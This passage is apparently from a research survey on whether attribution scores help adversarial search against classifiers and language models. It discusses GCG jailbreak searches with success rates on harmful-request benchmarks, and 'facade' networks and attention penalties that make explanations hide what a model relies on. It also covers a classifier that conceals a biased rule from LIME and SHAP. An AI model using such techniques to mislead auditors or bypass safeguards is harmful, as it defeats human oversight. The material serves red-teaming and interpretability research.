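| Proxy attention only | 94.0%, 9.3%, 851 | 91.0%, 11.0%, 550 | 92.4%, 11.7%, 121 |
| Target scores only | 95.3%, 8.0%, 695 | 90.2%, 10.2%, 475 | 94.3%, 10.1%, 100 |
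| Both | 96.4%, 7.5%, 563 | 92.6%, 9.8%, 366 | 95.1%, 9.6%, 66 |

Proxy attention beat the random order by about 3.5 points on every dataset and changed 18% to 30% fewer words. On IMDB and MultiNLI, it achieved about two thirds to three quarters of the gain in success rate from the target's scores, and on Yelp it slightly outperformed them. Combining the two sets of scores worked better than using either alone, so each seems to contain useful information that the other lacks.

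The query counts make this harder to interpret. The search that used attention weights from another model should have needed fewer queries than the random search, because it changed fewer words and getting the weights requires no queries to the target. Instead, it needed 68% more on IMDB and twice as many on MultiNLI. On IMDB, it used roughly 43 queries per changed word, compared with 18 for the random order.

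The attention model may rank words with many synonyms highly, and those words take more queries to try. Or this version of the attack may have still queried the target while ranking the words. Maheshwary and colleagues say that grouping similar texts saves queries by removing near duplicates, but their full attack groups texts only during ranking, when a version based purely on attention should make no queries. If the target did influence the ranking, the 3.5-point lead can't be credited to the attention model alone.

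### Are proxy scores unfaithful?

An attribution computed on one model can be fairly accurate about another, so guided search may still need faithful scores even though scores from the wrong model work. Two classifiers trained on reviews will probably both rely on words like "gorgeous" and "dull", so a list of important words for one will be roughly right for the other. Hossam and colleagues based their attack on this assumption.

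Their results offer a little support for it. Changing the architecture of the proxy model changed how well the attack worked. If any sensible order worked equally well, the choice of proxy should hardly matter. They also report results only for the best training dataset for each target, so an attacker who couldn't test several might do worse.

Failures that transfer from one model to another give a rough idea of how much the two models share. Maheshwary and colleagues tested an LSTM on texts they had altered to fool BERT, and its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 72.9% on IMDB and from 85.0% to 60.6% on MultiNLI. Texts altered to fool the LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy from 88.0% to 67.7% on IMDB and from 70.1% to 62.1% on MultiNLI. Across these four tests, the second model lost 11% to 29% of its correct answers, so most of the failures were specific to the model they were made for.

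These figures probably understate how similar the word rankings are, because two models can depend on the same word and still react differently to a particular synonym. A proxy could therefore be good at picking which words to replace but poor at picking their synonyms. TextFooler only needs the proxy to pick the words, because it tests the synonyms on the target.

Another possible explanation is that the proxy simply favors nouns and adjectives. None of these experiments compares the proxy with the part-of-speech rule described earlier.

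Even on the most favorable reading, the success of proxy scores limits what a red teamer can infer from a guided attack. If an attack succeeds with attributions from the target but would have worked nearly as well with attributions from a model trained on other reviews, its success is mostly evidence about which words matter for judging reviews, and only slightly about what the target has learned. The scores may still help because they are accurate, but only in the weaker sense that they are roughly right about a whole family of models.

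A better test would use the texts on which the two models' rankings differ most. Researchers could measure deletion scores on both models to find these texts, then run the search with each ranking. If information about the target matters, the proxy's ranking should lose most of its advantage on them. If it keeps its advantage, it probably helps for a simpler reason, such as that it favors certain kinds of words.

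### Images and driving

Software testers also use attributions to decide how to mutate a test input until a system fails. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution-guided mutation with random mutation on three tasks. The advantage over random was much larger than in most of the text attacks. With 100 random mutations, an LSTM failed on 32% of IMDB reviews, compared with 56% when SmoothGrad guided the mutations and 76% with LIME or integrated gradients.

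One likely reason is that XMutant keeps each mutation whether or not it brought the model closer to failing. Only the attributions, which XMutant recomputes after every mutation, guide its search. In TextFooler, the model's confidence guides the search even when the order is random.

In this test, XMutant used LIME and integrated gradients to choose the type of mutation as well as its location. One type adds a synonym next to an adjective or adverb, as in "promptly and quickly", which strengthens the word's effect. With these two methods, XMutant applied this mutation only to words that counted against the current prediction. SmoothGrad scores have no sign, so XMutant could use them only to choose where to mutate. SmoothGrad's lead of 24 points over random mutation is therefore the better estimate of how much choosing the location helps.

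The comparison also counts mutations rather than runs of the model, so it leaves out the many runs LIME needs to produce one set of scores. Chen and colleagues judged LIME too slow to be practical.

The second task more clearly separates the location of a mutation from its direction. The inputs were handwritten digits stored as curves, and each mutation moved one of the control points that define a curve. XMutant favored points near the hot areas of a heatmap of pixel attributions, then moved the chosen point either in a random direction or towards the center of the nearby hot area. The ranges below cover three attribution methods and two ways of choosing the point.

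| Choice of point | Direction | Failures after 200 mutations | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 15% | 70% |
| Guided by heatmap | Random | 21–27% | 76–82% |
| Guided by heatmap | Towards hot area | 60–77% | 92–99% |

Knowing where to mutate helped a little, but most of the gain came from knowing which direction to move. The direction may have helped because it was consistent, rather than because the heatmap was accurate. Random moves partly cancel out. After 100 moves of equal length, a point that always moves the same way is 100 lengths from its start, while one that moves at random is typically about 10 away. Moving points consistently towards any nearby spot might distort a digit faster than random moves. A fair control would give each point a fixed target chosen at random.

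Some of the misclassified digits also should not count as failures, because people could not recognize them either. Ten people looked at a sample and recognized the intended digit in only about 70% of the images from the guided search, and in a smaller share of those from random mutation. Correcting for this would therefore not remove the guided search's lead.

In the third task, a neural network steered a simulated car, and the mutations bent the road until the car left it. After 10 mutations, the random search had made the car fail on 51% of 55 roads, compared with 58% to 87% for the guided searches. By 30 mutations, the gap had narrowed, with failures on 84% of roads for the random search and 87% to 95% for the guided searches.

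Using the heatmap to choose which way XMutant bent the road made no consistent difference. XMutant could bend the road towards the lane with higher attribution scores, towards the lane with lower ones, or at random. With one attribution method, 87% of the roads had produced a failure after 10 mutations when the road bent towards the low-scoring lane, compared with 75% when it bent towards the high-scoring lane or at random. The difference is only about seven roads, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the heatmap showed which way to bend the road. Chen and colleagues suggest that the car's behavior varies too much between runs for the choice of direction to help.

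The choice of location in this task doesn't provide much evidence about faithfulness either. XMutant chose parts of the road where the heatmap changed most from one camera frame to the next, because earlier research had linked such changes to poor driving. These changes could indicate poor driving even if the heatmap were wrong about which pixels the steering depends on.

A tester could instead score parts of the scene by their effect on the failure. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) estimates how much each surrounding vehicle influences the tested car's actions and any collision, then mutates the most influential vehicles more often. Its estimates come from a linear model of recorded driving, so they miss vehicles that matter only in combination.

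Newer tools often combine attributions with other techniques, which makes it hard to tell what the attributions add. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) restricts mutations to the most salient regions of an image and searches those regions with Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose what to try next. The tool finds more failures, and more varied ones, than earlier tools on six image classifiers. But restricting the search to any small region would also make the optimization easier, because there are fewer variables to explore. A fair test of the saliency maps would therefore compare them with random regions of the same size.

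A guided search can beat a random one by a wide margin without using attributions. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) tests systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. Its search keeps a set of mutated inputs and uses five signals to choose which to mutate further, including how close an input is to changing the system's answer and how unusual it is. None of the signals scores the parts of an input, as an attribution would. With the same starting inputs, mutations and number of queries, the guided search beat random selection in all nine combinations of dataset and model. In one combination, it found failures at a rate of 12.68%, compared with 1.13% for random selection.

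## What happens to guided search when the scores are made misleading

A more direct test of whether a search uses the information in its scores is to corrupt them without changing the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues did this in 2020 by altering text classifiers so that their gradients highlighted irrelevant words. HotFlip then needed more swaps to make the classifiers fail, so the original gradients must have contained useful information. But the altered gradients may well have been worse than a random order, so the increase in swaps doesn't show how accurate the original gradients were.

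### A second network with misleading gradients

Wang and colleagues considered a developer who wants to hide from auditors what a model relies on. The developer controls the whole model and can change its gradients without changing its answers. To show this, they trained a small second network, which they call a facade, and merged it into an existing classifier.

They trained the facade to give every label about the same probability and to have gradient attributions that fall on chosen words. If $A$ is the set of positions to highlight and $a_j$ is the share of the total attribution at position $j$, the facade's training loss is

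$$-\lambda \sum_{j \in A} a_j - H(g(x)).$$

Here $g(x)$ stands for the facade's predictions and $H$ is their entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. The weight $\lambda$ was 1,000. One version of the facade highlighted the first word of the text, and another highlighted all the stop words.

The merged model adds the facade's outputs to those of the original classifier. The facade gives every label about the same score, so the prediction hardly changes. But the merged model's gradient is the sum of the two models' gradients, so the facade's gradient dominates if it is much larger.

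The developer can make the addition hard to spot by placing the two networks side by side within each layer and setting all the weights that would connect them to zero. The combined network has the same dimensions as the larger standard version of BERT and runs on the same code. Shuffling the rows and columns of the weights and adding a little noise to the zeros would hide the join further.

It may seem odd that a network with nearly constant output can have a large gradient. It can if the output has small, steep ripples, like the loss in the earlier example of a correct gradient that misleads an attacker. Suppose the gap between a classifier's two logits is $2u$, and a facade adds $0.01\sin(1000v)$ to it. At $v = 0$ the slope is 2 for $u$ and 10 for $v$, so saliency ranks $v$ first, yet no change to $v$ can move the gap by more than 0.01. (The ripple has to be in the gap, because adding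 the same amount to both logits would leave the loss gradient unchanged.)

After the merger, predictions matched the original classifier's on 99% of film-review sentences and 98% of sentence pairs, but the attributions changed almost completely. The table gives the share of texts in which the top-scoring word was a stop word.

| Task and attribution | Original | Merged | Merged, with regularization |
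|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, gradient | 13.9% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Sentiment, integrated gradients | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.7% |
| Sentence pairs, gradient | 5.1% | 79.2% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, integrated gradients | 4.0% | 3.9% | 6.2% |

The basic version had little effect on integrated gradients. In the example above, they would give $v$ a score between -0.02 and 0.02, because they measure the total change that $v$ causes along the path from the baseline. In the regularized version, Wang and colleagues first trained the original classifier to have small gradients, so that the facade's gradients stood out more. This partly worked against integrated gradients on sentiment but had almost no effect on sentence pairs.

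The manipulation affected the scores less in question answering and reduced accuracy more. The top-scoring word was a stop word in 40.8% of cases, up from 12.1%, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 77.0% to 73.4%.

### More swaps for HotFlip

The version of HotFlip in this experiment always swaps the word with the largest gradient. On the original sentiment classifier, 31.7% of the sentences flipped after one swap. With the facade that highlighted the first word, a similar share, 31.4%, needed two swaps. HotFlip typically wasted its first swap on the first word, then worked much as it had on the original classifier. The check on the target model limited the damage from one badly wrong score.

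The stop-word facade did more harm because most sentences contain several stop words and HotFlip tried those first. With regularization, the average number of swaps rose to 6.6 for sentiment and 5.5 for sentence pairs. Wang and colleagues show results for the original classifier and the unregularized version as histograms, not averages, so the exact size of the increase is unclear.

The regularized figures may also overstate the effect of misleading gradients. Regularization retrains the classifier, and earlier researchers had proposed penalizing gradients to make models harder to fool. Some of the extra swaps could therefore be due to a more robust classifier. HotFlip also needed more swaps in the unregularized results, which don't have this problem.

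Another complication is that HotFlip uses the gradient to choose both the position and the replacement word. This version did not require the new word to keep the old one's meaning, so it could make a positive sentence negative by replacing "of" with "foul". When almost any position can hold a damaging word, a bad choice of replacement may weaken the attack more than a bad choice of position. Researchers could separate the two effects by taking the positions from the merged model's gradients and the replacements from the original model's.

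The experiment also lacks a random-order control. Take the earlier example of a 20-word sentence with four vulnerable words, and suppose that eight of the other words are stop words. A search that tries all the stop words first and then picks at random reaches a vulnerable word on try number

$$8 + \frac{12 + 1}{4 + 1} = 10.6$$

on average, compared with 4.2 for a random order. A large slowdown is therefore what we should expect from scores that are worse than random, even if the original scores were only slightly better than random.

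So the result shows that how well HotFlip works depends on its gradients. It doesn't show that the gradients of ordinary models are faithful, because the slowdown would be expected whether search needs accurate scores or only a rough ordering.

Researchers could use the facade to run the test suggested earlier, in which the scores gradually become less accurate. Multiplying the facade's output by a number between 0 and 1 shrinks its gradient in proportion and leaves the predictions almost unchanged. They could raise that number in steps and compare HotFlip with a random order at each step.

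### Failures that the search no longer finds

The search can slow down without the model becoming safer, because the facade adds so little to the output that most texts that fool the original classifier should also fool the merged one. A red teamer could find these texts with a method that ignores gradients. Wang and colleagues expect LIME and SHAP to be unaffected, and TextFooler's deletion scores should be too. They recommend using several analysis methods that differ as much as possible.

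In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how many failures can go undetected. They divided a sentiment classifier's logits by a small number before computing its probabilities. This never changes which label scores highest, but it pushes the model's confidence in each prediction towards 100%. Average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98%.

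TextFooler then seemed much less effective. It had cut the original classifier's accuracy from 89.0% to 17.8%, but with the rescaled confidences it left accuracy at 54.4%. When the researchers rescaled the logits back to a sensible range, searched again and tested the resulting texts on the overconfident classifier, accuracy fell to 17.8%, the same as for the original classifier. Two of three other attacks followed the same pattern. The third was weakened less, leaving accuracy at 37.7% instead of 31.4%.

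With two labels, rescaling shouldn't change the order of the deletion scores. Confidence rises with the gap between the logits, so the deletion that shrinks the gap most still causes the largest drop. The likely cause is rounding. Logit gaps of 4 and 5 give confidences of 98.2% and 99.3%, but dividing the logits by 0.1 turns the gaps into 40 and 50, and a computer normally stores both resulting confidences as exactly 1. Useful and useless deletions then get the same score, as do good and bad substitutes.

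Raina and colleagues found that some training methods meant to make classifiers robust accidentally produced the same overconfidence. A classifier trained with one of these methods kept 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler, but only 18.4% after recalibration. The gradient masking described earlier has the same effect.

### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers have also tampered with attention weights in the dispute over whether these weights explain predictions. Most of the models they used were LSTMs with a single attention layer. The LSTM produces a vector for each word, and the attention layer combines these vectors into one weighted average, which the model uses to predict the label.

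Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. On IMDB film reviews, $\tau$ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, which means they agreed on about 69% of pairs. Between attention and deletion scores, it was about 0.30. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, $\tau$ between attention and gradients rose to 0.65.

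"Attention is not Explanation" also describes a search for very different attention weights that left a trained model's output almost unchanged. The model itself was kept fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. The search found such alternatives for many texts, although less often when a few words strongly indicated the label, as in hospital records of patients with diabetes. The paper acknowledges that gradients and deletion scores are not ground truth, and that many irrelevant words could lower their correlations with attention weights.

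Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the second experiment. The alternative weights came from a separate search for each text, not from a model that would produce them. A 179-word text also has 179 weights to adjust while keeping a single output fixed, so, unsurprisingly, many settings work. They wrote that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible.

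They also checked whether the models needed attention. On two news datasets, a model forced to give every word equal weight did almost as well as one that learned its weights. They dropped these datasets because attention can hardly explain the predictions of a model that doesn't need it.

In their test most relevant to guided search, they gave attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights pick out important words, they should help this network too. The adversarial weights came from a full model trained to match the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the original's. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both false positives and false negatives and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and the diabetes and anemia data are hospital records.

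| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped more than those the simple network learned itself. On both sets of film reviews, the adversarial weights were much worse than equal weights. Ordinary attention therefore contained information about which words matter, and adversarial training destroyed much of it. On the anemia records, the adversarial weights worked as well as the LSTM's, perhaps because they stayed closer to them.

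Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, made the manipulation more targeted. They chose tasks in which they knew which words the model needed, and penalized it for attending to those words. If $m$ marks the forbidden words and $\alpha$ is the list of attention weights, the penalty is

$$-\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^T m),$$

which grows without limit as the forbidden words take all the attention.

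One task was to tell whether a biography described a woman or a man, with labels based entirely on pronouns. An LSTM gave the pronouns 96.8% of its attention and classified every biography correctly. After training with the penalty, it gave them less than a millionth of one percent and still classified every biography correctly. Accuracy was only 63.3% when the pronouns were removed from the text, so the model was still using them.

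BERT could do the same. Pruthi and colleagues added an unrelated sentence to each film review, so that only the review itself revealed the sentiment. The attention head that focused most on the review had given it 96.2% of its attention. The penalty cut this to less than 0.01%, and accuracy hardly changed (90.7% compared with 90.8%). Smaller models did worse on this task. For example, an LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%.

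The models kept using the pronouns despite the penalty. An LSTM passes information between neighboring words before the attention layer, so the vector for the word after "she" can carry the gender. With the attention on pronouns set to exactly zero, the LSTM still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly. A simpler model that couldn't pass information between words learned longer vectors for the pronouns instead. A vector that is 1,000 times longer contributes as much with a weight of 0.001 as the original does with a weight of 1.

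The manipulation also fooled people. Three graduate students looked at biographies with highlights showing the attention of a model that predicted, partly from gender, whether someone was a surgeon or a physician. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. They still rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals.

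### Why a manipulable score can still be informative

These experiments show that misleading scores are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for hiding the words it uses. The facade and the attention penalty both needed a special term in the loss to do that. Manipulation is a serious concern when an outsider audits a model whose developer has something to hide, but much less so when a developer looks for failures in its own model.

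Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested ordinary attention in something close to a guided search. They set attention weights to zero one at a time, in different orders, until the model changed its decision. Starting with the highest weights often changed the decision sooner than a random order did, but following the gradient with respect to each weight usually changed it sooner still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order was the faster of the two on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was.

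Removing the top attention weight alone rarely changed the model's decision. In one type of model, 84% to 90% of documents kept their label both when the researchers removed the weight on the most attended sentence and when they removed the weight on a random one. Attention was therefore a rough guide, which fits the view that a search can benefit from scores only somewhat better than chance. However, the experiment removed weights inside the model, while an attacker can change only the words.

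This difference may also explain how a manipulated score can remain accurate in a narrow sense. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) ranked internal vectors by attention weight and by how much information they carried about the output. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.92 with the best combination of LSTM and attention. When they trained models adversarially, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had done, the correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.09.

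The adversarial models' attention still tended to favor informative vectors. But an LSTM moves information between positions, so an informative vector may not correspond to an important word. The scores could therefore identify informative vectors correctly but still point to the wrong words for a text attack to replace.

Wen and colleagues pooled vectors by attention rank across a whole dataset, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the ranking is right for a particular text. The correlation was also much lower, averaging 0.45, for dot-product attention, the form that transformers use.

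### Attacks guided by manipulated attention

No one appears to have published an attack guided by deliberately manipulated attention. The closest is the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, but it took its attention weights from a separate, unmanipulated network. Penalizing attention in the target model would not affect those weights.

The models from Pruthi and colleagues would suit the missing test. Changing "Ms." to "Mr." in a biography shouldn't change whether a model labels the person a surgeon, so if the label flips, the red teamer has found a real failure. Suppose a biography has 100 words, six of which indicate gender, and the manipulated attention ranks those six last. A search that follows this ranking reaches its first gender word on try 95, while a search in random order takes 14.4 tries on average. Deletion scores should still lead a search to the gender words wherever the prediction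 depends on them.

Such a test should include the original model's attention and a random order. The random order would be the baseline for measuring both how much the original attention helps and how much harm the manipulated attention does.

### Fooling LIME and SHAP

Methods that only query the model can be manipulated in a different way. LIME and SHAP, for example, test a model on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They trained a detector to recognize the altered inputs, then built a classifier that applied a biased rule to records that looked real and a harmless rule to the rest.

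In one experiment, the biased rule predicted whether a defendant would reoffend from race alone, and the harmless rule used a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set, although the classifier's predictions on the real records always matched the biased rule. SHAP was harder to fool. It ranked another feature above race for 84% of defendants, and the classifier matched the biased rule on 91% of real records. On two other datasets, the classifier matched the biased rule on only 75% and 80% of records, so hiding the bias from SHAP also meant following the biased rule less often.

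A red teamer who followed the LIME scores would start with the made-up feature, and changing it would have no effect as long as the record still looked real. Changing race alone would flip the prediction if the detector classified the new record as real, but the classifier would switch to the harmless rule for any record that looked artificial. Testing features in random order would probably find this failure sooner than following the scores.

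*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) proposed multiplying each feature's LIME and SHAP scores, since the two methods fail under different conditions. LIME works until the detector is quite accurate, then fails abruptly, whereas SHAP starts to fail earlier but more gradually. The combined score identified the bias reliably until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then gradually got worse.

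But Chauhan and colleagues tested it only against detectors built to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. Multiplying the scores may also be a poor way to combine them, because the product is zero if either method gives a feature a score of zero. A developer might therefore need to fool only one of the methods.

The problem persists in newer kinds of models. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) demonstrates targeted manipulation of explanation maps for models based on CLIP, which matches images with text, without changing the predictions. Manipulation doesn't always require changing the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarizes earlier work in which barely visible changes to an image greatly altered its gradient attributions but left the prediction nearly the same. A red teamer could check for this by computing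 the scores on several slightly different copies of an input and comparing the resulting search orders.

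## What gradients and attention tell a search on large language models

Most of the experiments so far were attacks on classifiers that choose between a few labels. A large language model writes text one token at a time, and a search for inputs that trigger some behavior can put any token in any position. Google's Gemma 2 models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a ten-token text has roughly 2.6 million variants that differ in a single token. A search can test only a tiny fraction of these at each step, so a good way of choosing which ones to test should help.

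### Shortlisting swaps with the gradient

A common choice is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), a 2023 method that builds on HotFlip. As *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes it, the search starts with an arbitrary text and a loss that is low when the model behaves as the searcher wants. One backward pass gives HotFlip's estimate of how much each token swap would change the loss, and the search shortlists the most promising tokens for each position. It then runs the model on some of the shortlisted swaps, keeps the one with the lowest true loss, and repeats.

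The gradient and the true loss therefore do separate jobs. If $L(s)$ is the true loss after swap $s$, each step picks

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s \in C} L(s),$$

where $C$ is a random sample from the gradient's shortlist. A bad estimate can fill $C$ with useless swaps or keep good ones out, but it can't make the search prefer a worse swap to a better one that it has tested.

Gradient estimates are likely to be bad when the new token's vector is far from the current token's. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradients to look for tokens that a model can't process properly, traces errors in earlier methods to this distance. It searches only among tokens close to the current one.

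### Searching for text that activates a feature

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how well the estimate works on the harmless task of finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from 2024. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activity that ideally stands for one concept. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns these directions. One feature responds to the Marvel films, another to words like "bit" and "little", and another to magnets. *ContextBench* (2025) traces this kind of search to research on vision models, where researchers used gradients to generate images that strongly activate particular neurons.

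The task suits the question because the researchers can tell whether the search succeeded by reading the feature's activation directly from the model, without using a second model as a judge.

Cardoso and colleagues replayed recorded GCG runs for 50 features. At each step, they drew 64 new swaps from the gradient's shortlist of the 1,024 best-ranked tokens and noted which ones raised the activation. The improvements came almost evenly from all ranks of the shortlist, whereas an accurate estimate would have put most of them near the top. The best-ranked swaps still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because they tended to raise the activation more when they helped.

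This result makes the gradient look less useful than it is, because the shortlist contained only the top 0.4% of the vocabulary. A score can separate good tokens from bad ones across the whole vocabulary without ordering the best ones correctly, just as entrance exam scores may be poor predictors of which admitted students will do best. When Cardoso and colleagues drew swaps at random from the whole vocabulary, tokens with better gradient ranks produced more of the improvements.

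They also drew swaps from the model's own predictions of likely tokens, without using the gradient. The best-ranked tokens again produced an outsized share of the improvements, but so did the worst-ranked ones, which were mostly punctuation and formatting. The estimate therefore seems to rank such tokens too low, although these figures count improvements rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. Language models often predict punctuation, so these tokens may have been tried more often.

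### How a noisy score can still help

A search that keeps the best of many attempts needs one good swap, not a good average. Suppose that 1% of all swaps give a large gain and that each step tests 32 of them, as GCG did in this study. The chance of testing at least one good swap is

$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 27\%.$$

If the shortlist raises the share of good swaps to 3%, the chance becomes $1 - 0.97^{32}$, or about 62%. The search now finds a large gain more than twice as often, even though 97% of the shortlisted swaps don't produce one. The order within the shortlist doesn't matter, because the search samples from it at random. The shortlist only has to contain a higher share of good swaps than the full vocabulary, just as a direction only has to have a positive cosine with the gradient.

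How much the shortlist helps depends on how many swaps the search tests per step. With 1,000, a random sample would almost certainly include a swap with a large gain too, and the shortlist would help mainly by containing more of them.

In practice, GCG had a modest lead over a beam search that doesn't use gradients. The beam search keeps a set of promising texts, extends each with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the best results. Across 486 features from six layers of the model, GCG found a stronger activation on 56.4% of the features, a lead that is unlikely to be due to chance. GCG did better in the early layers, while the beam search was slightly ahead in the last ones.

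Cardoso and colleagues then combined the two. Their hybrid starts with a beam search, then mixes swaps shortlisted by gradient with swaps drawn from the model's own predictions. It beat GCG on 70.4% of the features and the beam search on 84.0%.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the gradient. The beam search can only add tokens to the end of a text, while GCG can change any position. The hybrid also keeps separate groups of texts so that they don't all converge on the same solution. GCG with a randomly chosen shortlist would be a better control.

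Luck and the starting text also had large effects. GCG runs that began with the same text typically reached activations that differed by 20% of the strongest activation in a reference dataset. Starting from model-written text worked better than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

The gibberish that GCG often produces can be informative. Three raters judged how clearly each text showed the pattern that its feature responds to, and GCG's texts with stronger activations got higher ratings ($r = 0.645$). This evidence about the feature rests on the measured activation, so it would be just as good if the gradient had been inaccurate. The strange-looking parts may also affect the model's output. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found that replacing a single token with a marker for an unknown word generally changed the output more in optimized prompts than in natural ones.

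### Replacing the gradient with a prediction

If the gradient is used only to make a shortlist, an approximation that takes less compute might be enough. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's activations partway through a forward pass, which avoids the slow backward pass. Their version of GCG uses the predicted gradient to shortlist token swaps, but still chooses among them using the true loss.

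They tested both versions on harmful requests from two public benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The table gives attack success rates for two of the three models. The last column gives the rates when they added random text without searching.

| Model and benchmark | Computed gradient | Predicted gradient | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% |
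| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

On the newest model, Qwen3-4B, neither version succeeded on more than 5% of requests. The differences between the two gradients are small enough to be due to chance, but the predicted gradient was faster, producing 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second where the attacks worked at all.

The random text leaves out both the shortlist and the check, so it is not a random-order control. Comparing against it shows that searching matters, but not that the gradient does. A random shortlist with the same check might have done nearly as well as either gradient.

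In another set of attacks in the same paper, Ciosek and colleagues moved the model's input vectors directly along the gradient, without comparing candidates by their true loss. With ten steps, replacing the gradient lowered the success rate on HarmBench from 72.1% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.3% to 15.4% for Llama-2-7B. They suggest that errors build up from step to step. These attacks differ from GCG in other ways, but the result is what we would expect if GCG works with inaccurate gradients because it checks the true loss.

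Even without that check, a more accurate gradient did not always work better. In one single-step attack on Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.33 to 0.43 with the true gradient. On HarmBench, a predictor fitted to JailbreakBench prompts was less accurate than one fitted to HarmBench's own prompts (0.33 versus 0.39), but attacks using it succeeded more often (20.7% versus 12.6%). Attacks using the exact gradient succeeded 6.1% of the time. One possible reason is that a prediction fitted to many examples smooths out small local variations that can make an exact gradient misleading.

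Fitting the predictor for this attack took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the time it saved made up for that only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked inputs. A red teamer also has to refit it for each model and may have to when the prompts change. In a different single-step attack on Qwen3-4B, using the prediction raised the number of successes per second from 0.65 to 4.11 but lowered the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8%. A red teamer who wants many failures quickly might accept that trade, but one who wants to know whether a particular input can fail probably would not.

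### Saliency in long prompts

GCG ranks possible swaps, but a red teamer may also want to know which parts of an existing prompt an answer depends on. This is harder when the prompt is long. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven attribution methods by hiding a sentence with a made-up password in a long, unrelated text and ending the prompt with a question about it. After confirming that the model answered correctly, they computed how much each token contributed to the answer.

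Only the opening instructions, the password sentence and the question should matter. The hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on these parts. The table shows the hit ratio for four of the seven methods, for equal scores on every token, and for a new method the researchers propose. TokenSHAP approximates Shapley values, and AT2 learns its scores from attention weights.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
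|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient saliency | 11.5% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| New method | 41.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods break down in long prompts, but much of the fall in the hit ratio occurs because the score is spread over more unrelated tokens. On Mistral, AT2 gave the average relevant token 3.3 times the score of the average unrelated one in the short prompt and 8.2 times in the long one. A search that works down a ranking depends on these relative scores, not on the total. The averages can still hide unrelated tokens with very high scores, and one heatmap showed many such tokens, including punctuation and common words like "the".

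That explanation doesn't apply to gradient saliency. By the same calculation, its ratio was only about 1.5 in both prompts, so it barely distinguished the password sentence from the filler. The test assumes, without measuring it, that the filler has no influence. Ten thousand tokens of filler could plausibly change the model's confidence even if they don't change its answer.

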